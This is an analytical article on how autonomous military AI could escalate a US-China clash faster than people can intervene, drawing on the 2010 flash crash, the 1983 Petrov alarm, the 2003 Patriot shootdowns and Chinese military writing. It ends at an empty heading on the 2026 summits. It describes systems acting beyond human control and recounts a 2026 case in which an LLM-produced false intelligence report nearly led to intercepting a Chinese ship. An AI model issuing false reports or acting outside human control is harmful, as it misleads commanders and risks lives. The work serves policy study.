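# Flash war and escalation risks from military AI between the United States and China

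## The claim, its terms and the accidents behind it

A flash war is a conflict that automated systems on both sides escalate faster than people can intervene. The term comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell sharply and recovered within about half an hour while computer programs did much of the trading. Analysts of military AI apply it mainly to the United States and China, because both have nuclear weapons, both are building AI into their forces, and their ships and aircraft regularly meet at close range in the western Pacific. No flash war has happened, so the warning rests on older accidents, theory, what the two militaries write and say, and wargames and simulations.

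The claim is that a military gains speed by letting machines find targets, decide and fire, and that its rival then feels pressure to do the same. Once both have done so, a small clash, say between two patrol drones, may grow into an exchange of missiles before any commander understands what is happening. Leaders would then have to choose their next step, perhaps including a nuclear one, with little time and a poor picture of how the fighting began. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, is the argument's best-known proponent. He now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. "How do you end a war that's happening at superhuman speeds?" he asked on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He thought that fighting on that scale might be several decades away.

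### Kinds of escalation

Escalation means that a conflict grows in scale or violence, whether or not anyone planned it. Accidental escalation comes from something nobody ordered, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised act. For example, a software fault might make an uncrewed patrol boat fire on a coastguard cutter. Inadvertent escalation begins with a deliberate act that one side did not expect the other to see as escalatory. In a limited naval fight, for instance, a destroyer might hunt down what its captain takes for an ordinary attack submarine. If the submarine carries nuclear missiles, its government may conclude that an assault on its nuclear forces has begun. Deliberate escalation is intended, as when an admiral sinks a frigate to show that his government will go further.

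Warnings about flash war concern accidental and inadvertent escalation, which would often occur together in practice. For example, a captain might deliberately switch a ship's defences to automatic as a precaution, and the ship might then accidentally fire a missile at a misidentified drone.

Most American writers use "strategic stability" narrowly, to mean a condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressure to strike first. Chinese writers mean something wider by it. Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns whether a crisis itself creates such pressure. Both depend heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, since a government that is sure of this ability can risk waiting. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, refers to the systems that warn of attack, inform leaders and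 carry their orders. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that rivals agree on, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, to make them less likely to misread each other.

### What the two militaries are building

China's armed forces are preparing for what they call intelligentized warfare, in which AI drives sensing, command and weapons. Xi Jinping called for faster development of intelligentized forces in his report to the Communist Party congress in October 2017, and the term has been common in Chinese military writing since.

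American officials have tended to talk about speed. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, spoke of operating at "machine speed". *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes the attraction as being able to act inside an opponent's decision loop, meaning before the opponent has decided what to do.

In the newest American step, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets targets of naming a nominee for commander by 7 January and reaching a first operating capability by 1 October 2027. It also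 notes that a new combatant command needs authorization from Congress. The memo's two signatories wrote that the secretary can delegate his existing powers if no legislation comes. The command's approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in quantity, so that an enemy spends more on fighting them than they cost. The mission does not specify how much the systems may decide for themselves, which is what matters for flash war.

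A system has a human in the loop if it cannot take a given action until a person approves it. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that senior American officers often say they want this, but official policy does not require it for weapons in general. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, however, the Pentagon committed to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

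Weapons already fire without case-by-case human approval in one narrow field, missile defence. Warships and air-defence batteries have had automatic modes for shooting down incoming missiles since at least the 1980s, because a crew facing several at once has no time to approve each shot. Militaries have little experience of using these modes in combat.

This is why so much of the argument relies on three accidents from 1983, 2003 and 2010. The computers in those accidents followed fixed rules rather than using modern AI. Newer military systems learn patterns from data, and some include large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can answer questions, give advice and play a role in a simulated crisis. None of the accidents set two hostile automated forces against each other. Each one illustrates part of how a flash war might happen, but someone still has to argue that those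 parts would occur together.

### The flash crash of 2010

People set off the crash at 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, when a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Markets were already nervous about Greek debt. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale took about 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using a mix of manual trading and programs that took account of price.

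The reason was a feedback loop, which the two American market regulators described in a joint report. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carries an edited summary. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought the first contracts and soon tried to sell them. With few other buyers, they sold to one another. This raised the trading volume, and the selling program sold faster because it set its pace by volume. In about 15 seconds, the fast traders passed more than 27,000 contracts back and forth and ended up holding only about 200 more than before, while the price fell another 1.7%.

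Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), who had access to the trading records, report in *The Flash Crash* that the contract lost 5.1% over 13 minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price rose 6.4% in the next 23 minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders made the fall worse but did not cause it.

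Writers on war tend to remember that five-second halt, which bound everyone in one market and calmed it. But pauses also did damage that afternoon. Many firms had built their own into their trading programs for protection, and these helped drive traders out of another market. As prices fell the pauses kicked in, a good number of firms pulled out altogether, and for some shares there was nobody left to trade with. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000.

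The exchanges cancelled the absurd trades that evening. Within weeks the regulators brought in circuit breakers for individual shares, which stopped trading in a share across the country for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. The programme covered the S&P 500 companies from June and a wider group from September. A second flash crash still hit exchange-traded funds on 24 August 2015, according to Encyclopedia.pub, which also reports that federal prosecutors charged a trader that year with fraud and market manipulation. The charges included the use of "spoofing" algorithms, which place orders to mislead other traders. The trader had been active just before the 2010 crash.

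The way the trading programs interacted carries over to war. Each program did roughly what its owner had set it to do, but together they produced a result none of the owners wanted, too fast for a person to step in. The recovery carries over much less well. The traders shared an exchange that could stop all of them at once and rules that let officials cancel the worst trades afterwards. Scharre's argument about war starts from the absence of anything like this between enemies.

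### The false alarm of 1983

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, a Soviet command centre south of Moscow received a satellite warning that the United States had launched a missile, followed by warnings of four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". He froze for some seconds, then telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. He thought the odds that he was right were about even. He knew he was right only after 23 minutes had passed without an explosion.

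Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. A surprise attack seemed unlikely, and an American first strike would surely involve more than five missiles. The satellite system had entered service only the previous December and had a poor reputation. The satellites' visual images showed no launch, and the radar operators saw nothing either. A commission later found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. A reconstruction in Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* suggests that near the autumn equinox the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that clouds acted as mirrors.

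Pavel Podvig (2025) calls the danger in the Petrov incident "somewhat exaggerated" in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the fullest expert account. In the popular version, Petrov kept the warning from his superiors and so prevented a nuclear war. The BBC tells it that way and describes retaliation as almost certain had he passed the alert on. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* holds that war could easily have followed if he had trusted the machine. Podvig writes that the alarm went up the chain of command automatically and apparently reached the General Staff, and that Petrov's assessment followed it. Several more command centres stood between him and any decision. Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear detonations on Soviet soil before ordering a launch. On a warning alone, the most the leadership could do was issue a "preliminary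 command", which readied the communication links for a launch order without giving one. Podvig thinks the alarm would probably have been identified as false anyway.

His version is more convincing, though he warns that the Soviet record is fragmentary and relies on memoirs and interviews. It fits other episodes he describes. In January 1978 a radar commander showing his equipment to a party official ran a training program without telling anyone, and a warning of a simulated Chinese missile attack reached the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the missiles were due to hit. Some years earlier a technical fault had sent an alert order to about thirty command centres of the rocket forces, and all but one recognised it as a mistake.

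People did keep the false alarm from escalating, and they could do so because many of them were involved, not just Petrov, because procedure gave them time, and because they knew the equipment was bad. All three conditions can change. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has mentioned the option of using nuclear weapons on reliable data that missiles are on their way, which would leave less time, although Podvig doubts that practice has changed much. Operators of a warning system with a good record also have less reason to doubt an alarm than Petrov had.

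### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American crews in Iraq who operated Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, had been taught not to have such doubts. During the invasion, in March and April 2003 according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly jets and killed the three people aboard. The computer had classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

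The Patriot's error rate depends on whether it is measured per target fired on or per aircraft observed. American Patriot units fired on eleven targets in the war, and two were friendly aircraft, a rate of 18% that the Army called unacceptable. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared the deaths with the 41,000 coalition flights and some 60 Patriot units involved. With that much traffic, the radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to occur somewhere. Both measures are fair, because an automatic weapon can be right almost every time it observes an aircraft and still be wrong in nearly a fifth of the cases where it fires.

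The task force blamed the electronic system for telling friend from foe, which performed very poorly, as it had in training exercises for years. It also blamed the batteries' weak links to other units, which often left a crew with nothing to check its own screen against. Another fault was the operating procedure, which was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, although there were about 4,000 friendly flights over Iraq for every enemy missile the batteries engaged.

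In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), John Hawley diagnosed Patriot crews with automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. (MANPRINT is the US Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) He wrote that Patriot units had a culture of "trusting the system without question", which had grown stronger after the system's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War. Tests had shown that the software sometimes confused one kind of target with another, but the crews' training did not cover this. Hawley put little blame on the operators, who did what the Army had taught them. His point matters for any policy that relies on a human in the loop, because a person who has learned to approve whatever the machine proposes adds very little safety.

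Both reports recommended giving operators more control. In the fatal Patriot incidents, a machine and its crew fired on their own side, and no enemy system fired back. A third incident in the same weeks came a little closer to an exchange of fire. A Patriot radar mistakenly tracked another American fighter, and the pilot, who thought the battery was an enemy missile site, attacked it and hit a radar.

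## How machine speed could widen a clash, and the objections

The pilot who attacked the Patriot battery was on the same side as its crew, so neither had a reason to keep fighting once the mistake became known, but enemies would. Paul Scharre set out his argument about enemies in *Army of None* (2018), which has a part called "Flash War", and has since developed it in articles, interviews and CNAS reports.

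### Scharre's argument

Scharre begins with a competition in speed, which he describes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) as a security dilemma. The steps one state takes to protect itself make its rivals less safe and lead them to respond. If one navy lets its patrol boats fire without waiting for an officer, the other navy's officers become too slow, so it automates too. Neither gains a lasting lead, and both have less control over their boats. Robert Work worried about an enemy whose machines made worse decisions than American officers but made them faster, and asked how the United States would respond.

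This kind of competition doesn't have to cost much. Scharre rejects the phrase "arms race" partly because the Pentagon spends a small share of its budget on AI research, which one estimate put at $5 billion, or about 0.7%, in fiscal year 2020. But once a boat has the sensors and software to choose its own targets, removing the officer from the decision may take little more than a change of settings.

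The weak point in this argument is the assumption that faster decisions win. They clearly do against incoming missiles, but it is much less clear that a fleet gains by deciding in two seconds rather than ten minutes whether to sink a frigate. Scharre accepted in 2021 that people and machines together made better decisions than machines alone. He told 80,000 Hours that what works on the battlefield will decide the question, and that militaries never really know what works until they fight a war.

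Competition may also lead developers to test less. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, and that condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The pressure to skip tests came from the programme's own schedule, not from competition with a rival.

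Even thorough tests would leave a gap, because a navy can try out its boats against each other and against its guesses about the enemy's boats, but not against the enemy's real software. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), which Scharre wrote with the political scientist Michael Horowitz, explains why this matters most in a tense standoff. A human captain can follow an order like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", whereas an autonomous boat follows its programming even when the rules no longer make sense. Its commanders cannot foresee every situation it will meet, so by sending it out they commit themselves in advance to actions they might not choose at the time, even if nothing malfunctions.

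Horowitz and Scharre also wrote that the most advanced AI could not understand broad guidance. That claim is out of date, since large language models now routinely handle loosely worded instructions. Scharre was more tentative on the podcast, saying that AI systems might eventually understand the consequences of their actions as people do. Better understanding would help each side's boats carry out their government's wishes, but the two sides' software would still interact for the first time in a crisis.

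If rival states' military AI systems interacted badly, no outside authority could halt them the way the Chicago exchange halted trading during the 2010 flash crash. Scharre drew this contrast in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018). The states would have to agree on any pause themselves.

The last part of the argument is that such a war would be hard to end, because leaders would be commanding forces that act faster than leaders can decide. To stop, each government would have to get an order through to all its machines and then believe that the enemy's machines had stopped too. In Foreign Affairs' *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024), Scharre wrote that the competition will probably end in war at machine speed and beyond human control. The drones in Ukraine are still a long way from this. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that people control most of them remotely and that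 the drones hardly cooperate with one another.

### An illustration with patrol boats

In an invented example, two fleets of autonomous boats meet near a disputed reef. They take turns, each going one step higher than the other's last move. Step one is a blocking manoeuvre, step two is a warning shot, step three is radio jamming, and step ten is a missile attack on a port. The numbers serve only to show what sets the pace of escalation.

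Each step takes as long as the decision plus the weapon's travel, so the total time to reach the top is T = n × (d + w), where n is the number of steps, d the decision time and w the travel time. The table uses assumed decision times of two seconds for a machine and five minutes for an officer.

| Who decides | Weapon travel | Time per step | Time for ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | Almost none | 2 seconds | 20 seconds |
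| Officers | Almost none | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Machines | 10-minute missile flight | About 10 minutes | About 100 minutes |
| Officers | 10-minute missile flight | 15 minutes | 150 minutes |

At close range, automation shortens a clash from 50 minutes to 20 seconds, which is too little time for any government to do anything useful. When each step has to wait for a missile to arrive, automation shortens the clash by only a third, and the two governments still have more than an hour and a half to telephone each other.

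Now suppose a person must approve every step above the third. The exchange stops after six seconds, with some radios jammed. If only one fleet has this rule, the exchange still stops within eight seconds, as long as the other fleet's boats only respond. But if those boats keep firing, the fleet with the rule loses boats while it waits for its officers, and its navy will want to drop the rule. The rule also depends on officers questioning what the screen shows, which the Patriot crews did not do.

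The illustration supports one objection to Scharre, that flash war is a threat only where decision time sets the pace of fighting. It does so in cyberattacks, jamming, encounters between drones or boats at close quarters, and last-ditch missile defence. Much of a war over Taiwan would depend on slower things, such as missiles that take minutes to arrive, governments that argue for hours and ships that sail for days. *Once were warriors*, The Economist's review of *Army of None*, likewise singles out weapons that activate themselves, for example to answer a cyberattack, as carrying some risk of escalation. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* states the political half of the objection in its title. Scharre himself thinks wars will probably still end only when people have suffered enough for politicians to stop them.

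The objection makes a rapid, unbroken escalation from a patrol-boat clash to nuclear war look unlikely. But a government whose satellites detect a missile launch could respond before the missile lands, so the flight time would not delay its response. A very short automated clash could also make a slower war more likely. For instance, an exchange of cyberattacks might spread into computers that serve nuclear command, and officials in the government that owned them might spend the next few hours deciding whether a first strike was coming.

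### Routes to nuclear use

CNAS researchers took a wider view in CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023). They describe five pathways by which military AI could raise the risk of armed conflict or the threat of nuclear war between the two countries:

- many separate improvements that together give China a military edge
- AI's effects on decision-making and information
- uncrewed autonomous systems
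- intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance
- command, control and communications

Flash war falls mainly under the third and fifth. The first has little to do with speed, because a China that felt stronger might start a war deliberately. The CNAS researchers want Washington to negotiate confidence-building measures with Beijing, but also to constrain China's military AI and keep America's at the cutting edge. That second piece of advice is hard to reconcile with Scharre's account of how the competition in speed begins. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a later CNAS report by Jacob Stokes, Colin Kahl and colleagues, focuses on nuclear weapons and includes Russia as a third rival. Russia complicates matters because sensors that the United States builds to track Russian submarines may alarm Beijing too.

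The RAND Corporation, a research institute whose clients include the Pentagon, had raised the nuclear question earlier. According to OODA Loop, it held workshops where specialists in nuclear security and AI looked ahead to 2040. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn wrote up the results in 2018. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes two of the worries. AI that sifts large amounts of sensor data might lead a country to believe that its nuclear forces had become easy to find, and commanders might order strikes on the advice of AI assistants that someone had fed false information. Lohn also said, according to ScienceBlog, that governments may feel pressure to use AI before it is mature.

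Workshops collect informed opinion, and *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that arguments of this kind have hardly gone beyond literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative wargames. RAND ran one of those wargames, after which its report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) recommended evaluating how escalatory new systems are.

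Horowitz, Scharre's co-author in 2021, has since become the most useful critic of the nuclear part of the argument. He worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024. He sets out the main routes to nuclear use in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* and gives reasons to doubt each.

**Automated early warning.** Software could learn to recognise missile launches faster than people do. But it would have to learn from simulated attacks, because no nuclear missile attack has happened, and an enemy might find ways to fool it. A military that trusted it might keep fewer watch officers, or have officers who were less willing than Petrov to disbelieve an alarm. Horowitz questions why any military would automate early warning completely, since armed forces test their systems, know that algorithms fail, and want full control over weapons of mass destruction.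 He adds that faster detection could give leaders more time to think. Scharre makes the same case for careful use of AI in nuclear command.

This is a good answer to the fear of a machine that launches missiles by itself, but a weaker one to the fear of an officer who has stopped questioning the machine, since a military that wants control can still lose some of it that way. The extra minute may not help much either. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

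**Tracking missiles and submarines.** Countries protect their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack by keeping missiles on trucks and submarines that move around. Drones that watch roads continuously, seabed sensors in narrow straits, and software that combines their data might let an enemy track these forces. A government that expected an attack to destroy them would feel pressure to fire first.

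Horowitz replies that an attacker who finds a truck-mounted launcher still has to destroy it. The attacker has to pass the location to a weapon, and the weapon has to get there, by which time the truck has moved. To disarm a large country, the attacker would have to do this for every truck at once while the defender tried to hide them. At sea, small underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly, and monitoring even the narrow passages that Chinese submarines must use would take an enormous number of sensors. Technology also makes hiding easier. In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) advise the American military to look for ways to use AI for deception.

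Physics supports Horowitz's argument for now, although he concedes that the danger would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. AI has already done so. In a 2017 survey he cites, AI researchers expected on average that it would be about 45 years before an algorithm could do mathematical research, and AI did it within ten. But his case about submarines depends at least as much on batteries and underwater communication, which better software does not directly improve. Whatever the technology can actually do, a government may feel pressure to strike first if it believes that its enemy can find its missiles, and neither side is likely to reveal how well its tracking works.

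**Shared command systems.** Some radars, satellites and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An American targeting system might select a Chinese communications hub for a strike because it directs anti-ship missiles. If the hub also carried orders to nuclear units, Beijing might mistake the strike for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces, which would be inadvertent escalation. Horowitz's general reply is that nuclear war plans already allow for setbacks in a conventional war, but he grants that shared systems complicate this argument. This route is the most worrying of the four because he has no better answer to it. Hirsh (2025) reports in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* that experts find it increasingly hard to keep nuclear and conventional targeting decisions apart.

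**Launch on warning and delegated authority.** A government that expects a very fast conventional war may fear losing its leaders or its missiles before it can decide anything. It could respond by planning to launch on warning, before the incoming missiles hit, or by authorizing commanders in advance to launch without further orders. Horowitz says that AI makes this worse than other fast weapons do, because it adds the temptation to leave the judgement to an algorithm. But he also thinks that leaders dislike limiting their own choices, and that even a rapid conventional defeat would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence.

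The historical record only partly supports him. By most accounts, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that would check for a response from the General Staff after detecting a nuclear attack. If it got none, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets to broadcast the order. Experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. Still, the Soviet government badly wanted control of its weapons, and it seems to have planned to give up some of that control because it feared losing its leaders.

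### Trust and the second strike

Horowitz thinks the worried and the unworried may both be right, at different times. When a technology is new, people tend to believe it works better than it does. He calls this early stage the automation bias period and considers it the most dangerous. As evidence he cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. The people with the aid missed events it had missed, and they followed its bad advice even when their other instruments were right.

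A trust gap comes after some disappointments, when the technology has become better than its reputation. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, kept using muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available. A military in this position might reject software that could have caught a false alarm. In the calibrated period, experience has brought beliefs about the technology into line with its performance.

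Horowitz calls this model notional, and it fits AI less well than other technologies because crews learn a system's faults over years of use, while developers now replace leading AI models within months. Some militaries may never leave the first stage, or may return to it with every update.

Horowitz's main thesis, which does not depend on the stages, is that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in its nuclear forces in dangerous ways, because it gains little from the extra speed and has a lot to lose from an error. The United States fits this pattern. When the Air Force was developing its B-21 bomber, the general in charge of its bombers and nuclear missiles said he wanted a crew on board, particularly for nuclear missions. Russia, which is weaker in conventional forces, has announced an uncrewed nuclear torpedo called Poseidon. Horowitz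 expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to feel more tempted by automation. These are only a few cases, and he presents the thesis as a question to be settled in the coming years.

China's choices are harder to predict. Horowitz suggests that autocratic governments may take more risks with nuclear AI because they distrust their own soldiers, but that they also dislike handing power to anyone or anything else. If his thesis is right, American efforts to track Chinese missiles could be dangerous even if they never succeed, because they would give Beijing a reason to automate. The thesis covers only nuclear forces, and Horowitz accepts that AI in conventional war could strain strategic stability even if every state were careful with its nuclear systems. He therefore does not dispute the first half of Scharre's argument.

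For now, the Pentagon's behaviour fits Horowitz's expectation of caution. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI for nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" there. Some work continues, such as using AI to protect nuclear command networks from hackers. The department is focusing on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and it used AI for analysis and planning in its operations in Iran.

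The use of AI in intelligence analysis has already led to a close call between the United States and China. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced the false report with a large language model. Officials found the error shortly before the planned operation, according to *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026).

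Biddle's title overstates what happened, because the interception never took place and China might have responded only with a protest. The case still resembles the fear raised in the RAND workshops, that commanders would act on bad advice from AI, although nobody seems to have planted the false information. It was not a flash war, because people read the report, believed it and drew up plans slowly enough for somebody to find the mistake.

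## What Chinese scholars write and what the two governments have agreed

Chinese military researchers have described much the same danger as Scharre, in journals that few Americans read. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed more than 50 Chinese articles on AI and the future of war in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (2024). The great majority of the writers worried that conflicts could spiral out of control. His review grew out of a longer CSET report, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, which draws on 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022. The Chinese writers are officers and researchers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), defence industry engineers, and academics. Most have ties to the PLA or the arms industry, so they are warning about systems that their own employers want.

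### What the researchers fear

The first cause they give is speed. AI quickens military operations, and commanders may hand decisions to machines to keep up. Engineers also can't fully explain why a complex system acts as it does, and a commander who can't predict his own forces will probably misjudge the enemy's as well. Some authors expect countries in a hurry to deploy systems before testing them properly, a worry Scharre shares. Others fear losing control of autonomous weapons, or think that using AI in cyber attack and defence could escalate a fight between computer networks.

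Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology write that large-scale military use of AI will "further increase the uncertainty and uncontrollability of crisis outbreaks and escalations". Other authors imagine autonomous systems pushing the two sides towards "infinite escalation". Chinese scholars also fear that unexpected behaviour by an AI system in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) might make nuclear command less reliable and so lead to an accidental nuclear conflict.

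In almost every article that discussed escalation, the Chinese scholars argued that AI would make it harder to control, although Bresnick doesn't say how many such articles there were. This is informed opinion, like the views RAND gathered in its workshops, because the scholars have never seen a war between AI-enabled forces either. They have probably read American work on the subject, so their agreement with it isn't fully independent. They also wrote before large language models came into wide use, and were thinking mainly of autonomous weapons and software that supports commanders.

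### War situation control

The warnings contradict a concept in Chinese military theory called "war situation control", which holds that leaders can steer a conflict by deliberately raising or limiting its scale, pace and intensity to serve their political aims. On this view, a crisis offers opportunities that a skilful government can seize. According to PLA guidance from 2013, measured escalation can help achieve political objectives. The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, an official text that guides Chinese military thinking, also emphasises controlling escalation.

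According to Bresnick, Chinese theorists have grown more cautious in recent years but still seem optimistic that planning and technology can control the course of what they call informationized local wars. These are limited regional wars in which networks and information systems matter most. The theorists are less confident about controlling nuclear escalation.

Beijing's conduct has been consistent with the theory. It cut off military channels with Washington after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and it did not answer calls from the American defense secretary when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. Senior American officials think China carries out risky manoeuvres near American forces and refuses to talk so that those forces will operate elsewhere. The two militaries reopened their channels in late 2023.

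This kind of pressure depends on leaders being able to stop. If leaders in Beijing want to go no further than a warning shot and then see what the other side offers, they need to observe each response and choose the next step themselves. In a clash at machine speed, they could no longer choose how much risk to take.

A Chinese government that accepted this argument would have a selfish reason for restraint, which is a better basis for an agreement than goodwill. But if technology lets a commander control a war, the government might instead conclude that the remedy is better AI. Bresnick found no indication that Beijing would soon change its official guidance on crises.

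### The meanings of strategic stability

Some Chinese writers use "strategic stability" in the narrow American sense, while others apply it to the whole political and military relationship between great powers. In a joint statement in June 2016, China and Russia rejected the purely nuclear meaning as too limited and added political conditions, such as respect for the UN Charter and for each country's interests.

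The broad meaning of "strategic stability" now has a place in relations between Beijing and Washington. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the official Chinese account of a meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, where the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". There, Xi spoke about trade, drugs, online fraud, AI and Taiwan. An American arms-control official would expect a plan with "strategic stability" in its title to be about missiles, while a Chinese official could reasonably expect it to cover arms sales to Taiwan.

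Chinese criticism of American military technology involves both meanings. The complaint is that AI would help American forces find China's mobile launchers and submarines, that accurate conventional missiles could then destroy many of them, and that missile defences could intercept the few missiles China managed to fire. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends entirely on weapons that would survive an attack. The Pentagon put the Chinese stockpile at a little over 600 warheads in 2024, compared with some 3,700 American ones. In its 2019 defence white paper, China accused the United States of undermining global strategic stability through its nuclear, space, cyber and missile-defence programmes, and described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon.

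Horowitz's doubts about tracking trucks and submarines apply here too, and China's nuclear build-up makes a disarming strike harder every year. The complaint is also convenient for Beijing, since it presents American technology as the source of instability while China develops its own sensors and missiles. But Beijing may still believe it, and because China's nuclear force is so small, its planners have less room for error than American planners.

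### How far the writings reflect policy

None of the articles in Bresnick's CSET review is authoritative PLA guidance, and academics in any country may worry about a weapon that their government is buying. The warnings could also serve diplomacy, because they support Beijing's appeals for American restraint. That suspicion is stronger for work that Chinese scholars publish in English or present at international conferences. The articles in the review, however, appeared in Chinese for a largely domestic readership, and they describe weaknesses in China's own technology, which would be odd in propaganda.

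The scholars in the CSET report are also enthusiastic about military AI, which they see as a unique opportunity for China to catch up with the United States militarily or overtake it. The PLA's purchasing also suggests enthusiasm. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, after most of the warnings had appeared. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) describes a rapid Chinese push to bring AI into the armed forces.

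A Chinese researcher can think that AI makes war harder to control and still want China to have it, because he expects the United States to have it. American officers have both feared and bought military AI for years. The articles are therefore good evidence that people inside the Chinese defence establishment understand the danger, but they give little reason to expect that China will hold back.

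### Pledges up to 2024

China set out its official position on military AI in December 2021, in a document for a UN arms conference in Geneva. It called on countries, especially major ones, to develop military AI prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. It also called for weapons to remain under human control, with people able to suspend them at any time. It listed miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts among the dangers. Much of this is advice to other countries, and the line about absolute advantage probably refers to the United States.

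In 2018 China said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify. Among other things, the weapon must be impossible to switch off once started and must kill indiscriminately. A patrol boat that could be switched off would fall outside the ban even if it chose and attacked targets for a week without human approval.

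American policy is strictest about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision, which includes the work of warning systems, and for actions that carry it out. For other weapons, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". A captain can arguably exercise that judgement by deciding when to switch a ship's defences to automatic.

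Joe Biden and Xi made the first joint commitment on military AI in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also spoke of developing military AI prudently and responsibly, which is close to the language of China's 2021 paper. Neither side gave up much, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. But Xi accepted a specific limit on military AI at a time when China was staying out of more detailed texts. China had not joined the American-led 2023 political declaration on military AI, and in September 2024 it did not endorse a "blueprint for action" that about 60 countries supported in Seoul.

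The Lima statement covers less than the American policy of 2022 because it concerns only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jamestown, a Washington research foundation, points out that militaries could use AI in many parts of NC3, from processing early-warning data to choosing targets, and still keep people in that decision. Chinese experts see both opportunities and risks in such uses. For example, software in a warning centre could read the satellite data, rate the alarm as certain and prepare three options. A leader would then have four minutes to choose one. This would satisfy the Lima statement, although it would leave out most of the people who helped to stop the false alarm of 1983.

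### The summits of 2026

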